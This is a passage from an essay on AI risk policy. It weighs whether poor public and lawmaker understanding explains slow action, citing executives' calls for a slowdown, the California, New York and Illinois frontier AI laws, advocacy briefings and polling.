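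The behavior of company heads is harder for the deficit model to explain. As Kestin and Soares mention, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept building more powerful models. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call.

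In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The laws would let the government block risky training and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These executives may have learned something between 2023 and 2026, especially how quickly AI was starting to speed up its own development. But they already accepted that the danger was serious, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the delay. Competition is a better explanation, because a company that waits 90 days alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while a law would make all of them wait. DuPont had a similar reason to support international limits on CFCs.

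David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, sees a less admirable motive. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That could be true even if the executives are sincerely worried. Calling for a law is also easier than accepting scrutiny now. In the exchange with Burnham, Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

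### Three state laws

American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which is the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

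These laws are the strongest protective actions described here, because companies have to obey them. There is much less evidence about what caused them. The incidents of summer 2026 can't explain California's law, which was already in force. Legislators must have understood enough about AI to write the bills, but that doesn't show that better understanding got the bills passed. To test that, researchers could compare the votes of legislators who received briefings with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

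Americans elsewhere also want rules for AI, so public opinion doesn't explain why California, New York and Illinois acted first. All three have Democratic majorities and large professional legislatures, the kind most likely to engage with information about AI in Schiff and Schiff's experiment. Early AI policymaking had looked bipartisan. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* examines whether that will last, using survey answers from 129 state legislators and the debates over other AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If the parties divide, a briefing that works with one may fail with the other.

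The earlier laws may also have helped bring about the later ones. A legislator who can adapt another state's bill has less to learn and draft, much as the American cities in DellaVigna's study found it easier to change an existing letter than to start sending a new one.

Under the laws, outsiders can also use published safety frameworks to compare companies, and officials receive incident reports about problems they might otherwise never hear about. Experience with the Toxics Release Inventory suggests that disclosure can change how companies behave, but that their reports need checking.

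### Who can do what

How a person can act on a warning about AI depends on their position. The table lists the main protective actions and obstacles to them that more information about the danger would not remove.

| Person | Possible actions | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Write to a representative, vote on the issue, join or fund a campaign | One person has little influence, and an election is about many issues |
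| Employee | Raise concerns with managers, report dangers to regulators, sign an open letter, refuse a project or resign | Loss of income or career, confidentiality rules, replacement by someone less worried |
| Legislator | Question ministers, hold hearings, propose or amend bills, vote for rules or testing budgets | Party loyalty, lack of parliamentary time, the need for a majority |
| Developer | Test models, admit outside evaluators, report incidents, restrict or delay a model | Cost, investors, competitors who don't do the same |

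Citizens are in the weakest position, because nearly everything they can do works by influencing someone else. They are therefore likely to doubt that they can make a difference, and this doubt is partly justified, given how few signatures ControlAI's 10,000 emails produced. A developer can reduce the danger directly by not training or releasing a model, but bears the resulting losses alone.

### Is public understanding the bottleneck?

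ControlAI argues that a lack of information is an obstacle to action on AI risk. Its report describes an "awareness gap", in which most of the public and most decision-makers have never heard that superintelligence might cause extinction. Preventing it would take money, diplomacy and years of attention, and ControlAI thinks no country will commit these without genuine conviction. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) says that ControlAI first built awareness among parliamentarians, and that conversations about a ban became easier once they understood the problem. ControlAI can also point to Canada, where one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months and parliamentary hearings followed.

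Opponents of this view reply that the public already wants regulation and isn't getting it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polls in which 89% of British people wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But recent US federal policy has removed barriers for the industry. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, people chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. If majorities like these haven't produced federal standards, larger ones may not either, because lobbying, competition with other countries and the low priority voters give to AI would remain.

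The polls don't settle the dispute, because people can agree with a pollster without having to act on it. ControlAI can accept that 80% of Americans favour rules and still say that few understand the danger well enough to change their vote over it. That reply has some merit, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any failure to act could be blamed on people not understanding deeply enough. The best available test is the behaviour of the company heads, who kept competing even though they had signed a statement about extinction and had more information than almost anyone.

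There is also some evidence that it matters what the public talks about. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff compared how federal policymakers and the public discussed AI over time. Policymakers' attention tended to follow public discussion of AI's economic effects, but not of its ethical implications. The method can show which came first, but not whether public discussion caused policymakers to pay attention. If the pattern holds for discussion of extinction risk, a campaign could teach millions of people about superintelligence without getting much attention from policymakers, unless those people also connected it to their jobs.

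The two sides differ partly over whose understanding they mean, the public's or politicians'. Burnham's account suggests that a prime minister may need to learn how fast AI is changing even when most voters already favour regulation. A campaign with three staff members can meet a few hundred lawmakers more easily than it can educate the public. But lawmakers who sign a statement still have to persuade ministers, and a minister who agrees may find, as the company heads did, that nobody wants to be the first to slow down.
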